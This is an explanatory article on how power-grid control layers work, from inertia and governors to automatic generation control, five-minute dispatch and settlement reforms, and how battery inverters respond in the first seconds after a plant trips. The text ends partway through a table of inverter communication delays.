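# How faster computation and markets merge the layers of power-grid control, and what this means for human decisions and AI

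## What are the layers of grid control, and why were they kept apart?

An electric power grid links power plants to consumers over a shared network of wires. The wires store almost no energy, so production has to match consumption at every moment. Several layers of control share this work. Each has its own task, speed and decision-maker, and passes targets to the faster layer below it. The fastest layer acts automatically within seconds, while the slowest consists of people who write rules and plan years ahead. Cheaper computation, shorter market intervals and batteries have sped up some layers and merged others. This raises the question, also asked about AI, of whether faster control moves decisions from people to machines.

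### Balance and frequency

Most large power plants make alternating current with heavy rotating generators, and all the generators on one network turn in step. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, compares each network to a single large machine. Frequency is the speed of that machine in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). The nominal frequency is 60 Hz in North America, which has four such networks, and 50 Hz in Europe.

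When consumers draw more power than the turbines deliver, the difference comes from the energy stored in the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. Frequency is thus a running measure of the imbalance, and any device connected to the grid can read it without receiving a message. Small mismatches partly correct themselves, because electric motors connected directly to the grid draw less power as they slow.

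### One lost power plant, layer by layer

When a large power plant trips, it suddenly disconnects from the grid. NERC treats the loss of a generator as a daily event, so the layers of control regularly respond to such losses.

When a grid loses generation, the remaining generators at first keep feeding the full load by giving up some of their energy of motion, which slows them down. This effect, called inertia, happens without anyone making a decision. The more rotating mass a grid has, the more slowly frequency falls after a given loss, and the more time the other layers have to act. NERC assigns inertia roughly the first 12 seconds. In one recorded event in western North America, frequency reached its lowest point about 10 seconds after the loss.

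Primary control, the automatic local response to a change in frequency, starts within those same seconds. The classic device for this is the governor, which senses the generator's speed and adjusts the flow of steam, water or fuel to the turbine. A typical governor has a "droop" setting of 5%, which means that a frequency error of 5%, or 3 Hz, would change the plant's output by its full capacity, so an error of 0.06 Hz changes it by 2% of capacity. Engineers choose the setting in advance, and the governor then applies it on its own.

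Governors alone cannot bring frequency back to nominal, though. Their extra output is proportional to the frequency error, so if the error fell to zero, the extra output would too, and frequency would drop again. The grid therefore settles slightly below nominal. If the governors cannot stop the fall, relays disconnect blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

EDF Energy gives a second-by-second timeline of a large loss in Britain. Thirty seconds after the trip, one block of automatic response switched on because frequency had dropped below 49.7 Hz, and it delivered its full 200 megawatts (MW) a second later. At 50 seconds, frequency had recovered to 49.86 Hz. The control room then turned to replacing the fast services with slower ones, a job for the first half hour.

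Secondary control brings frequency back to its nominal value. In most places it takes the form of automatic generation control (AGC), a central signal that adjusts power plants over tens of seconds to minutes. On a large network several system operators, the organisations that keep a grid balanced and secure, each look after one area, and AGC must also restore the power exchanges they have agreed with each other. Each area's computer combines the two errors into one number, the area control error:

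ACE = ΔNI + b × Δf

Here ΔNI is the power flowing out of the area minus the scheduled outflow, Δf is the frequency error, and b is the frequency bias, a setting that converts hertz into megawatts. A negative ACE means the area is producing too little. The software adds up the error over time and keeps adjusting the participating plants' targets until the error is gone. Measurements typically arrive every two to six seconds, and the correction takes minutes.

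People can also carry out secondary control. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) defines it as covering both manual and automated dispatch from a central system. *CBA review for aFRP exemption* (2025), from the British energy regulator Ofgem, concerns Britain's exemption from the automatic version. In the manual version, control-room operators start the adjustments themselves.

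The next dispatch arrives within five or ten minutes. Dispatch tells power plants and batteries how much to produce or consume in the coming interval, normally at least cost. The plants that AGC pushed upward are not always the cheapest, and they have used up some of their reserve, the capacity held back for surprises. Dispatch moves production to cheaper plants, frees that reserve for the next event, and gives AGC a new base target for every plant. Optimization software usually works out the targets, while control room staff supervise and step in when conditions are difficult. During a week of extreme heat, low wind and reduced gas generation in June 2026, the British control room kept the system within its limits by working through the market and using demand flexibility, according to Dyke's *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*.

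Dispatch can call only on plants that are ready to run, and many large ones need hours to start. Unit commitment decides, hours or a day ahead, which plants to switch on. It determines how much inertia and spare capacity will be available to the faster layers when something breaks. Plant owners make offers, software typically picks among them, and the system operator can order further plants to start. If the lost plant stays out of service, the next day's commitment must exclude it.

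Planning and rule-making sit above these layers. Here, people decide how large a loss the grid must survive. The British security standard requires that a normal loss of up to 1,000 MW must not push frequency below 49.5 Hz (MacIver et al., 2021, *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system*). After a rarer, larger loss, frequency may go lower but must be back at 49.5 Hz within 60 seconds.

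The event in their title tested that rule. After a lightning strike on 9 August 2019, an offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 MW and a gas plant's steam turbine shed 244 MW. According to ESO, then Britain's system operator, total losses at that point came to 1,131 MW, and the rapid fall in frequency disconnected another 350 MW of small generators. The operator was holding automatic response for a loss of only 1,000 MW, so relays cut off customers to stop the frequency from falling further. No one in the control room could have changed the outcome in those seconds. The decision that mattered was to hold response for 1,000 MW, and people had made it long before.

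| Layer | Typical speed | Task | What it passes down | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Slows the change in frequency | Nothing; it gives governors time | Nobody (physics) |
| Primary control | Seconds to a minute | Stops the fall and steadies frequency | Commands to valves and other equipment in the plant | A local device, with settings that engineers chose |
| Secondary control (AGC) | Tens of seconds to about 10 minutes | Restores frequency and scheduled exchanges | Corrected targets for each participating plant | Usually software, sometimes control-room staff |
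| Dispatch | Every 5–10 minutes | Meets demand at least cost, frees reserve | Base targets for each plant | Software under human supervision |
| Unit commitment | Hours to a day ahead | Chooses which plants will run | A set of running plants, with their inertia and spare capacity | Plant owners, market software and operators |
| Planning and rule-making | Months to years | Sets the losses to survive and the limits to respect | Reserve requirements, frequency limits, new plants and lines | People |

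### From governors to AGC

Nobody designed this structure as a whole. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) traces its lowest layer to the fly-ball governor, which Christiaan Huygens invented in the 17th century and James Watt adopted for steam engines in the 18th. Early alternating-current stations ran several generators side by side, and keeping them stable took skill and a lot of manual work. The load dispatchers who did this work relied on mechanical devices, telephones, hand-drawn charts and experience, according to *Calculating the Grid* (Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople, 2025).

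Clocks helped connect power stations, which could share power if they kept the same frequency. A master station clock paired a pendulum with a motor that ran on the station's own current, so staff could see when the frequency had drifted. IEEE Spectrum reports that one company's clocks regulated more than 95% of electricity lines in the United States until the late 1940s.

Nathan Cohn and Robert Brandt independently came up with the idea behind AGC, and utilities have used it since the late 1940s. It was appealing because each area could do its part using only local measurements. By 1965, according to Cohn and colleagues, computers were helping to control load and frequency, forecast demand, track reserves and find the cheapest split of production among plants. The layers remained separate even though several of them now used software.

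### How a slow layer can ignore a fast one

Timescale separation means running each layer much more slowly than the one below, so that the lower one has settled before the upper one acts again. For AGC and the primary control beneath it, one formula captures the idea:

τ · dη/dt = −ACE(xₑ(η))

Here η is the correction that AGC adds to the plants' targets, and dη/dt is how fast that correction changes. The state of the fast part of the grid (frequencies, turbine outputs and line flows) is x, and xₑ(η) is the equilibrium that x would reach if η were held constant. The larger the time constant τ, the slower AGC moves. The error at any instant actually depends on the current value of x, but the formula uses xₑ(η) instead, on the assumption that the fast layer has already settled.

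Dall'Anese and colleagues check this by simulating two areas, each a copy of a standard test network, joined by two lines. AGC has a time constant of 64 seconds in both areas. Thirty seconds into the run, demand in the first area jumps by 50 MW.

In each area, primary control and frequency-sensitive demand together offset 17,016 MW for every hertz of error. With 50 MW of new demand, frequency therefore settles about 0.0015 Hz low (50 divided by 34,032, the total for both areas). Governors respond to frequency regardless of where the new demand is, so each area covers half of it, and 25 MW of unscheduled power flows across the connecting lines.

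The area control error then shows which area the imbalance came from. If b exactly matched each area's true response, the error would be −50 MW in the first area, which has the new demand, and zero in the second, so only the first should act. The simulation deliberately sets b 20% too high in the first area and 10% too low in the second, which gives errors of −55 MW and +2.5 MW. AGC then removes roughly 60% of the remaining error each minute.

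The simulation compares the full equations with an approximation that assumes the fast layer has already settled. After the first transient, the two sets of curves agree closely. Both come from simplified linear models, so the comparison tests the approximation but doesn't show how well a particular grid meets its conditions.

Simpson-Porco (2020) proved a more general result in *A Dynamic Stability and Performance Analysis of Automatic Generation Control*. If AGC is slow enough, an interconnected grid returns to a stable equilibrium and every area's error goes to zero, whatever bias each area has chosen. By then, engineers had been running AGC for about seventy years, relying on experience and on textbook analyses that covered only the final equilibrium. The proof assumes that each area has enough reserve and that governors respond in proportion to the error. It does not quantify "slow enough",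 but in practice AGC has time constants of 30 to 200 seconds, while most of the processes below it have time constants of seconds. When these timescales get too close, the layers can work against each other and the grid can become unstable.

### Why engineers kept the layers apart

The layers were kept apart partly because early operators had no alternative. A detailed model of a realistic transmission network can have tens of thousands of variables, and for decades no computer could have solved one in time to be useful, even if someone had gathered the data. Layering splits the problem into parts that each need little information. A governor needs the speed of its own generator. AGC needs the frequency and the power flows at its area's borders, and it doesn't have to communicate with the AGC in neighboring areas.

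Layering also keeps the grid stable without a detailed model, which a faster computer does not automatically do. *Diagonal Stability of Systems with Rank-1 Interconnections* (Simpson-Porco and Monshizadeh, 2021) notes that the precise model of a grid is "never known in practice" and that AGC does not rely on one. The behaviour of turbines and loads is uncertain, and measuring, filtering and sending signals add delay. A slow controller tolerates these errors because it gives their effects time to settle. It also lets neighbouring operators tune their systems without consulting each other. The paper also quotes an older judgement from the engineering literature that making AGC respond faster is "neither possible nor desired".

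Slow machinery was another reason to keep the layers apart. In the talk *Hierarchical Power System Control using Fast Inverter-Based Resources*, Simpson-Porco (2023) listed slow turbines and governors first among the causes of slow frequency regulation. A controller gains nothing by issuing commands faster than a turbine can follow them. Simpson-Porco added that operators had put robustness ahead of performance, which he thought was right, and that grids with plenty of inertia did not need fast rebalancing.

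Finally, separate layers give operators something they can understand and regulators someone to hold responsible. Each system operator in North America answers for its own area control error, and NERC lists different performance measures for primary and secondary control. For primary control in Texas, Texas RE's *BAL-001-TRE-3* requires a 12-month rolling average of how each generating unit responded to frequency disturbances. No person takes part in those responses as they happen, but someone can still find out afterwards which plant failed to deliver. If a single calculation set everything at once, it would be harder to tell who was responsible for a failure. These benefits may not have been motives for layering. The historical record points more to the wish to connect neighbouring systems while each operator kept running its own.

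Faster computers do not necessarily weaken all of these reasons at once. More computing power makes larger optimizations possible, but it does not speed up a steam turbine, reveal how a million motors will behave, or determine who is responsible for a blackout. Batteries remove the constraint of slow machinery because they connect to the grid through inverters, software-controlled devices that can respond in a fraction of a second, but the uncertain model and the communication delays remain.

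AGC is good evidence here because it was still slow by design in 2020, after four decades in which computers had improved enormously. In 1978 a researcher suggested that advanced decentralised control was unlikely to do much better than the traditional kind. Simpson-Porco wrote in 2020 that this conclusion still appeared to be right, and that real installations of the advanced methods were apparently rare.

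### Three meanings of "collapse"

If someone says that the layers of grid control are collapsing, the word can refer to any of three changes.

- *Shorter interval*: a layer makes the same decision more often. Dispatch that runs every five minutes instead of every hour is still dispatch.
- *Merged layers*: one calculation makes decisions that two layers used to make separately. Dall'Anese and colleagues call this time-scale compression, and their main example is a controller that restores frequency and finds the cheapest operating point together.
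- *Transfer to machines*: software makes a decision that a person used to make.

Any of these can happen without the other two. When utilities adopted AGC in the 1940s, a machine took over work that dispatchers had done by hand, but secondary control remained a separate layer. Britain could also automate its frequency restoration and keep it as a separate layer. In most places, merging AGC with dispatch would join two pieces of software without taking a decision away from anyone. Shorter intervals are harder to separate from automation, because an operator who can properly review a schedule once an hour may not be able to do so every five minutes. If the operator can't keep up, the decision passes to the software even though no one chose to hand it over.

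## How did power dispatch go from hourly to five-minute intervals?

Dispatch has the clearest history of shorter intervals, but that history involves three kinds of interval. The dispatch interval is how often a system operator sends plants new targets. The settlement interval is the period over which energy is metered and paid for. The trading interval is the length of the blocks of power that companies trade in advance, and those blocks shape the schedules that plants follow. In many markets, trading and settlement stayed hourly long after dispatch had moved to five minutes.

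### Least-cost dispatch and the price at each location

A running plant's incremental cost is the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour (MWh). *Real-Time Balancing Operations and Markets* (Hirst, 2001) describes a 500 MW plant whose incremental cost is $21/MWh at 350 MW and $22.60/MWh at full output. If power is worth $21/MWh and the plant stays on, it should run at 350 MW. Its start-up cost doesn't affect this choice because unit commitment has already accounted for it.

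With hundreds of plants, dispatch becomes an optimization:

minimise Σ Cᵢ(pᵢ)

subject to Σ pᵢ = D, and −Fₗ ≤ fₗ ≤ Fₗ for every line l

Here pᵢ is the output of plant i, Cᵢ(pᵢ) is the hourly cost of that output, and D is total demand. The flow on line l is fₗ, and Fₗ is the most that line may carry. Each plant also has a minimum and maximum output and a limit on how fast its output can change. In a market, the plant owners' offers replace the costs. The operator cannot choose the flows directly, because they depend on where power enters and leaves the network.

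The same calculation produces a price at each location, which is the cost of supplying one more MWh there. Suppose a windy region uses 50 MW and has plenty of wind power at $5 per MWh, while a distant city needs 500 MW and has gas plants at $40. The line between them carries at most 200 MW. The cheapest solution runs the wind farms at 250 MW and the gas plants at 300 MW. One more MWh costs $5 in the windy region and $40 in the city, because the line is full and only a gas plant can serve the city's extra demand.

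Ignoring losses, the general formula for the price at location n is:

πₙ = λ − Σ μₗHₗₙ

In this formula, λ is the price at a reference location, here the city. If a megawatt is sent from location n to the reference location, Hₗₙ is the share that flows over line l. μₗ is the saving from one more megawatt of capacity on that line. For the windy region, H is 1 and μ is $35, so the price is $40 − $35 = $5. In a real network, power takes many paths at once, and one full line can give hundreds of locations different prices.

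In Texas, the wind farms were in the west, and on windy days the transmission lines out of the region reached capacity. The average hourly price in the western zone was below zero in 819 hours of 2011, compared with four hours or fewer in each of the other three zones, according to Potomac Economics' *2011 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2012).

### Five-minute targets, hourly payments

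American utilities shortened the dispatch interval without waiting for markets. Hirst reported in 2001 that they typically re-ran their least-cost dispatch about every five minutes. A utility that owned both the plants and the control room could set the plants' output directly.

Once separate companies owned the plants, each needed a financial reason to follow its dispatch target, and that depended on the settlement interval. If the price is $30 per MWh in eleven of an hour's five-minute intervals and $990 in the other, the hourly average is $110. A 10 MW unit that runs only during the spike produces 0.83 MWh. It earns about $92 under hourly settlement and $825 under five-minute settlement.

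Now suppose the unit's running cost is $100 per MWh, and that it is too small to affect the price.

| | Profit under hourly settlement | Profit under five-minute settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only during the spike | $8 | $742 |
| Runs for the whole hour | $100 | $100 |

The dispatch software correctly dispatches the unit for only the five minutes the grid needs it, but hourly settlement gives the owner a reason to run it for the whole hour. For the other 55 minutes, the unit burns $100 fuel to replace power that costs $30, which wastes about $642.

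*Market Redesign 2000*, a memo to the board of California's system operator (Fluckiger, Lazic and Fuller, 2000), described the state's market as having ten-minute intervals but hourly settlement. A plant instructed to deliver energy in the first ten minutes could deliver it at any point in the hour without losing money. Some generators "chased the price", producing more than scheduled whenever they expected the hourly price to be good. The operator often had to call on two to seven times as much energy as it needed.

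It also relied heavily on regulation, the reserve that AGC moves up and down between dispatches. Regulation had averaged 1–1.5% of demand before the state restructured its power industry, but by 2000 it was about 5%, so AGC was in effect doing the work of dispatch at a higher price.

The proposed remedy was to dispatch imports as well as local plants every ten minutes, and to settle on the same interval, from 1 August 2000. Fluckiger and colleagues, who supported the plan, expected it to save $160–220 million a year, about half of it from buying less regulation. Their forecast assumed that regulation would fall by a third to a half, and they admitted that the plan had little support among market participants. The diagnosis was less controversial. A rival plan from two large utilities also included ten-minute settlement, and the dispute was mostly about how many prices each interval should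 have.

### How the intervals changed

Texas did shorten the dispatch interval itself. On 1 December 2010, ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, switched from pricing electricity by zone to pricing it at individual locations. Knowledge Problem's *Did Ercot's Shift from Zonal to Nodal Market Design Reduce Electric Power* describes a move from four zonal prices every 15 minutes to thousands of prices every five minutes. Settlement stayed at 15 minutes, and ERCOT continued to decide energy and reserves separately in real time until December 2025. In spring 2011, some plants' targets oscillated under the new design until ERCOT changed its software and began telling wind farms when it was curtailing them.

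Federal regulators then pushed the rest of the country towards shorter intervals. In 2012, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 764, which required transmission providers to let customers schedule power in 15-minute intervals. Many providers had allowed only hourly schedules. The change helped wind and solar producers, whose output can differ greatly from an hourly schedule.

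FERC's Order 825, *Settlement Intervals and Shortage Pricing in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (2016), required market operators to settle payments for energy at the same interval as they dispatched it. All six operators it covered already dispatched energy every five minutes. California, New York and the central-plains operator SPP also settled every five minutes, but New England, the Midwestern operator MISO and PJM, which serves much of the mid-Atlantic region, still paid hourly averages.

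New England adopted five-minute settlement on 1 March 2017, although it was already calculating prices every five minutes, according to ISO New England's *ISO-NE market changes for subhourly settlements, real-time fast-start pricing and DARD pumps* (2017). PJM followed on 1 April 2018. Australia's main market had dispatched every five minutes since it opened in 1998 but paid half-hourly average prices until it adopted five-minute settlement on 1 October 2021.

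Europe shortened the blocks in which power is traded. In most European countries, companies schedule their own plants to match what they have sold, so the length of a trading block affects when plants change output. Germany added 15-minute contracts to its same-day market in December 2011 (Remppis, Gutekunst and colleagues, *Influence of 15-minute contracts on frequency deviations*). The much larger day-ahead market kept hourly blocks until 2025. SDAC (2025), the project that links Europe's day-ahead markets, announced 15-minute blocks for delivery from 1 October 2025.

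| Change | Dispatch interval | Settlement or trading interval |
|---|---|---|
| California, planned for August 2000 | 10 minutes, now including imports | Settlement: 1 hour to 10 minutes |
| Texas, December 2010 | 15 to 5 minutes | Settlement: still 15 minutes |
| New England, March 2017 | Still 5 minutes | Settlement: 1 hour to 5 minutes |
| PJM, April 2018 | Still 5 minutes | Settlement: 1 hour to 5 minutes |
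| Australia, October 2021 | Still 5 minutes | Settlement: 30 to 5 minutes |
| Europe, October 2025 | Mostly left to plant owners | Day-ahead trading: 1 hour to 15 minutes |

Most of the reforms with specific dates brought payments or trading closer to the pace of a physical process that was already faster. The popular account that dispatch sped up from an hour to five minutes is therefore only partly right.

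### Effects on reserves and costs

A shorter dispatch interval should reduce the need for regulation, because supply and demand have less time to drift apart before the next set of targets. The best test is Texas, which bought less regulation after 2010 even though its wind capacity more than doubled, from 9,400 MW in January 2011 to over 21,000 MW by 2018. Over the same period, ERCOT's score on NERC's main measure of frequency control rose from 150 to nearly 180, where 100 is a pass and 200 is the maximum.

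It is harder to say how much of this came from five-minute dispatch. *Effect of market changes on the required amounts of frequency regulation* (Andrade, Dong and Baldick, 2018) compares requirements before and after a series of rule changes between 2007 and 2014, controlling for demand and installed capacity. The largest drop came with the December 2010 reform, and the paper identifies the shorter interval as the most likely cause. But the reform also introduced instructions to individual plants and a new day-ahead market. In addition, ERCOT set the first requirements under the new system by halving its past use of regulation, so part of the drop was an assumption, though the better frequency scores suggest that the assumption was safe.

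ERCOT's operations director, Dan Woodfin, gave a different explanation in a post for ESIG, an industry group. Average regulation requirements fell from about 580 MW in late 2010 to about 300 MW in 2017, which Woodfin credited mainly to better methods for calculating the requirement. The two accounts are compatible because Woodfin's figures start when five-minute dispatch began, so they mostly describe what happened after the initial drop.

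There is less evidence on cost. MISO's market monitor calculated for FERC that fossil-fuel plants received $35 million less in 2014 under hourly settlement than they would have under five-minute settlement. Separate compensation payments covered only a fifth of that shortfall. Ending this underpayment of flexible plants saves customers money only if the plants respond better as a result. The monitor argued that hourly settlement led owners to offer narrower operating ranges or slower output changes than their plants could manage.

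The reform's effect is also hard to judge from average prices. In Texas, the average real-time price rose 35% in the first full year after the reform, while natural gas became 9% cheaper. Potomac Economics attributed the rise mainly to extreme cold in February and extreme heat in August. At most levels of demand, electricity prices fell slightly relative to gas prices, which the firm thought might reflect a more efficient market.

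### Frequency jumps on the hour

Hourly trading caused measurable frequency swings on Europe's grid, because demand changes smoothly while generation that follows hourly contracts changes in steps. Suppose demand rises steadily by 8,000 MW during a morning hour while generation stays flat at the hour's average. Generation is then 4,000 MW too high at the start of the hour and 4,000 MW too low at the end. If demand keeps rising at the same rate, generation jumps by 8,000 MW at the start of the next hour, and frequency jumps with it. In the evening, when demand falls, generation steps down and frequency dips.

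With 15-minute blocks, each jump in this example is 2,000 MW and the mismatch never exceeds 1,000 MW, but the jumps come four times as often. Real plants take several minutes to change their output, which smooths the jumps.

Engineers call these predictable swings deterministic frequency deviations. The *Report on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2019), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, found that they made up about 85% of deviations larger than 0.075 Hz over two years. These swings use up reserves that operators hold for real accidents.

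On the evening of 10 January 2019, frequency was already about 0.03 Hz low because a frozen measurement on four lines between Germany and Austria had misled the German secondary control. The evening dip then lowered it to 49.808 Hz at 21:02, although no power plant had failed. Large industrial customers in France disconnected automatically, removing 1,250 MW of demand within five seconds. ENTSO-E's *Technical Report on the January 2019 Significant Frequency Deviations in Continental Europe* (2019) calls the deviation the largest since 2006. ENTSO-E's preferred remedy was to move trading and settlement to 15-minute intervals.

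The 2025 reform tested that remedy. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compares second-by-second measurements of grid frequency from October to December 2025 with those from the same months of 2024. Time spent more than 0.075 Hz above nominal fell by 73%, from 2.23 hours to 0.61, and time spent more than 0.075 Hz below nominal fell by 51%, from 3.49 hours to 1.70.

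The timing suggests that the reform was responsible. From July to September 2025, just before the reform, the grid spent almost eight hours outside those limits, which was comparatively bad for a summer. The next three months were the best October-to-December period in the data, which start in 2015 and omit 2019. But this is only one quarter of measurements, and Böttcher and colleagues note that a fall of similar size happened between 2017 and 2018.

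Some of the variation moved to the new block boundaries. The strength of the hourly pattern, measured at the 90th percentile of hours, fell by about 47%, while the quarter-hourly pattern grew by 30%. Many sellers still offer blocks that start and end on the hour, since a coal or gas plant loses money if it starts up for only 15 minutes. A large dip at 22:00 remained, probably because wind turbines slow down to meet night-time noise limits, which trading reforms don't change. Longer imbalances from forecast errors barely changed.

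### Software, meters and renewables

Utilities in the United States could already run five-minute dispatch before these reforms, so raw computing speed was not what held it back. Better software let operators include more of the network in the calculation, down to individual plants and locations. The difficulty of each problem still limits how often it can be solved. In ERCOT's *Wholesale Market Operations Update* (2010), the hourly unit-commitment run took an average of 10.3 minutes on the first day of the new market, which is fast enough to repeat every hour but not every five minutes. Dispatch is much simpler because it takes the set of running plants as given.

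Metering and billing slowed the move to shorter settlement intervals. An operator can dispatch a plant using live signals from the plant's control system, but to pay the plant for each interval, it needs records that both sides accept. New England's change required substantial work on the computer systems of both the operator and the market participants, according to ISO New England's *FERC approves change to five-minute settlement of real-time markets* (2016). PJM's change took a multiyear project with more than 60 employees. FERC (2016) limited the settlement requirement to suppliers, including customers paid to reduce demand, and let operators keep settling ordinary consumption hourly. California had planned a similar compromise in 2000, which would have spread each hourly meter reading from ordinary customers across the ten-minute intervals.

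Wind and solar power made short intervals more valuable, but they arrived too late to explain the first five-minute dispatch. They did change the inputs that the dispatch calculation needs. In 2018 the Texas software still treated wind output as constant for the next five minutes, and regulation covered the difference. ERCOT (2024) describes a version that includes expected changes in wind and solar output, so regulation mainly covers forecast errors. ESIG's *Setting Operating Reserve Requirements on an Evolving Power System* calls this kind of preparation "implicit reserve", because the schedule leaves plants ready for a change that would otherwise need a separate reserve.

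Lehner and Glau point out in *Impact of high PV and battery storage penetration and electricity market rules* that 15-minute products reduced the jumps in Europe, while growth in overall trading increased them. The shorter blocks were therefore partly a fix for a problem the market had created.

### Decisions that moved into the calculation

The clearest transfer of decisions from power companies to a grid operator took place in Texas. Before December 2010, ERCOT sent 15-minute instructions to a company's whole portfolio, and the company decided which of its plants would change their output. Since then, ERCOT's software has set a target for each plant. It is hard to know how much human judgement this replaced, because some companies probably already used software to choose.

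Control over when plants run within the hour also shifted from their owners to the grid operator. Californian generators that responded to the price were choosing their own minutes to run, and settlement by interval makes it costly to depart from the operator's choice. New England's operator encouraged the owners of the region's two pumped-storage plants to submit bids instead of fixing their own schedules. These plants store energy by pumping water uphill and can supply almost 2,000 MW within ten minutes. Owners can still limit how much a plant pumps each day and how often it starts, and the software picks the times within those limits.

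Hourly import decisions also relied on operators' judgement. In California in 2000, operators had to decide before each hour how many import offers to accept, and they couldn't reverse most of those decisions until the hour ended. Fluckiger and colleagues reported that operators sometimes accepted too few for fear of being stuck with too many, which pushed up prices later in the hour. Dispatching imports every ten minutes would have reduced the effect of a wrong guess.

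The dispatch calculation now includes a check on market power. A company that faces little competition because a transmission line is full could demand an extreme price, so the Texas software solves the dispatch problem twice. The first run applies only the network limits that leave enough competition and produces a reference price for each plant. The second run applies all the network limits, and no plant's offer can exceed the higher of its reference price and a preset cap. People write the test and check its results. After the first year, Potomac Economics concluded that the test was reducing some offers unnecessarily and recommended a change.

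Much of the human input still comes less often than every five minutes. Day-ahead markets continue alongside five-minute dispatch, and plant owners still decide what to offer. CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2025), the rulebook of California's system operator, requires them to submit real-time bids at least 75 minutes before the hour begins. The software then uses those bids for four 15-minute market runs and twelve five-minute dispatches. The rules also let the operator dispatch plants manually, or outside the normal market process when reliability requires it. In PJM, the pricing rules that FERC (2020) reviewed rely on "approved" dispatch solutions, so there is still an approval step between computing a solution and using it.

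## What do batteries change in the first seconds after a power plant fails?

In the first seconds after a large power plant trips, only inertia and primary control act, because even five-minute dispatch is too slow to help. A steam or gas plant takes about ten seconds to raise its output, while a battery can do it in one second or less. Enough batteries can therefore let a grid survive the same loss with fewer heavy generators running.

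### How fast frequency falls

The energy in a spinning generator is proportional to the square of its speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it. After a trip, the remaining generators cover the missing power from this store. The initial rate of change of frequency is therefore:

df/dt = −(ΔP × f₀) / (2E)

Here ΔP is the lost power, f₀ is the nominal frequency, and E is the energy stored in the machines still connected. The formula follows from the swing equation, the standard equation of motion for a generator, which Dall'Anese and colleagues also use. British documents such as Ofgem's *FRCR 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) give E in GVA.s, which here equals gigawatt-seconds.

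Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 120 GW-seconds of stored energy and loses 1.8 GW of generation. Frequency starts to fall at 1.8 × 50 / (2 × 120) = 0.375 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49.2 Hz in about two seconds. About one second later it reaches 48.8 Hz, where British relays start to disconnect customers.

In those two seconds the generators release only about 3.8 GW-seconds, or 3% of their stored energy, because frequency would have to fall much further to release the rest. That is about 1.1 megawatt-hours (MWh), a tiny amount for a grid battery. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO’s frequency containment provisions*, a study for Ofgem, points out more generally that any store of energy can do this job if it is large enough and can release its energy quickly enough.

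### Ten seconds or one

Suppose that steam and gas plants replace the whole 1.8 GW by raising their output steadily over ten seconds. On average, half the loss is uncovered during that time, so frequency would fall by 0.375 Hz per second × 5 seconds, or about 1.9 Hz, though relays would cut off customers long before it fell that far.

Batteries that wait half a second and then raise their output steadily, reaching full power at one second, limit the fall in frequency to 0.375 × 0.75, or about 0.28 Hz. The real dip would be deeper, because most batteries raise their output in proportion to the frequency error and would not yet be at full power. But the gap between 0.28 Hz and 1.9 Hz is too large for this correction to close.

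By the same arithmetic, a faster response can replace inertia. To keep frequency from falling more than 0.8 Hz, a grid relying on the ten-second plants would need about 280 GW-seconds of energy stored in spinning machines, while one relying on the batteries would need about 42.

With only 42 GW-seconds of inertia, however, the grid's frequency would start to fall at more than 1 Hz per second, and a rapid fall can disconnect small generators, as it did in Britain in August 2019. Britain has since replaced or reset most of the relays responsible. But NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026), from the organisation that succeeded ESO as Britain's system operator, still allows for up to 190 MW of generation that could disconnect at 0.5 Hz per second. More inertia would reduce the initial rate of fall, but a battery that has to measure a change before responding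 acts too late to do so.

### How an inverter responds

A battery supplies direct current, which its inverter turns into alternating current by switching electronic components on and off very rapidly. Two designs of the control software are common.

A *grid-following* inverter tracks the voltage wave that already exists on the grid. Its software runs an internal wave and keeps adjusting its speed until the two line up, a method called a phase-locked loop. The speed of the internal wave is then an estimate of grid frequency. The controller turns any error into a change in power:

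p = p* − D × Δf

Here p* is the scheduled output, Δf is the frequency error, and D is a setting in megawatts per hertz. If D is 200 MW/Hz and frequency is 0.25 Hz low, the inverter adds 50 MW. A governor follows the same proportional rule, but its response is delayed by a valve and a turbine. In the 2023 talk, Simpson-Porco gave 200 milliseconds (ms) as a typical time constant for an inverter's power response, so the inverter completes about 63% of a change in that time.

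A *grid-forming* inverter produces its own voltage wave, as a generator does. When nearby generators slow down, their wave starts to lag behind the inverter's. That difference in angle draws more power out of the inverter at once, before any software has estimated the frequency. The software then lowers the inverter's own frequency gradually:

M × d(Δf)/dt = p* − p − D × Δf

M represents the heavy rotor in a generator, but in an inverter the control software sets it, without any physical mass. The response also depends on the battery having spare power and on the electronics staying within their current limit. Once they reach that limit, the inverter no longer follows this equation.

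Dall'Anese and colleagues checked these equations against a much more detailed simulation of a test network with generators and both types of inverter. After demand jumped by 250 MW, the simple model's typical error in frequency was between 1.8% and 8.0% of the largest deviation, depending on the location. The simple model was least accurate in the first moments, when the difference between the two designs matters most.

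Most large batteries have been grid-following, meaning they need other equipment to supply a voltage wave. Britain's first grid-forming battery, at Blackhillock in Scotland, began providing stability services in 2025, according to NESO's *Electricity Markets Roadmap* (2026).

### Delays inside the plant

A large battery, solar or wind plant contains many inverters. Often a central controller measures frequency where the plant joins the grid and sends each inverter a command. The controller updates its commands at fixed intervals, and each command takes time to arrive.

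*Impact of Communication Delay and Sampling on Small-Signal Stability* (Ghimire, Venkatasubramanian and Torresan, 2025) lists these times for five plants on the French grid. If frequency starts to fall just after an update, the wait can be as long as the sum of the two times. The last column shows how far frequency falls during that wait at the rate in the example above, 0.375 Hz per second.

| Plant | Time between updates | Communication delay | Longest wait | Fall in frequency during the wait |
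|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 60 ms | 118 ms | 178 ms | 0.07 Hz |
| Solar | 500 ms | 100 ms | 600 ms | 0.23 Hz |
| Solar | 1,000 ms | 750 ms | 1,750 ms | 0.66 Hz |
| Wind | 150 ms | 9 ms | 159 ms | 0.06 Hz |
| Wind | 300 ms | 50 ms | 350 ms | 0.13 Hz |

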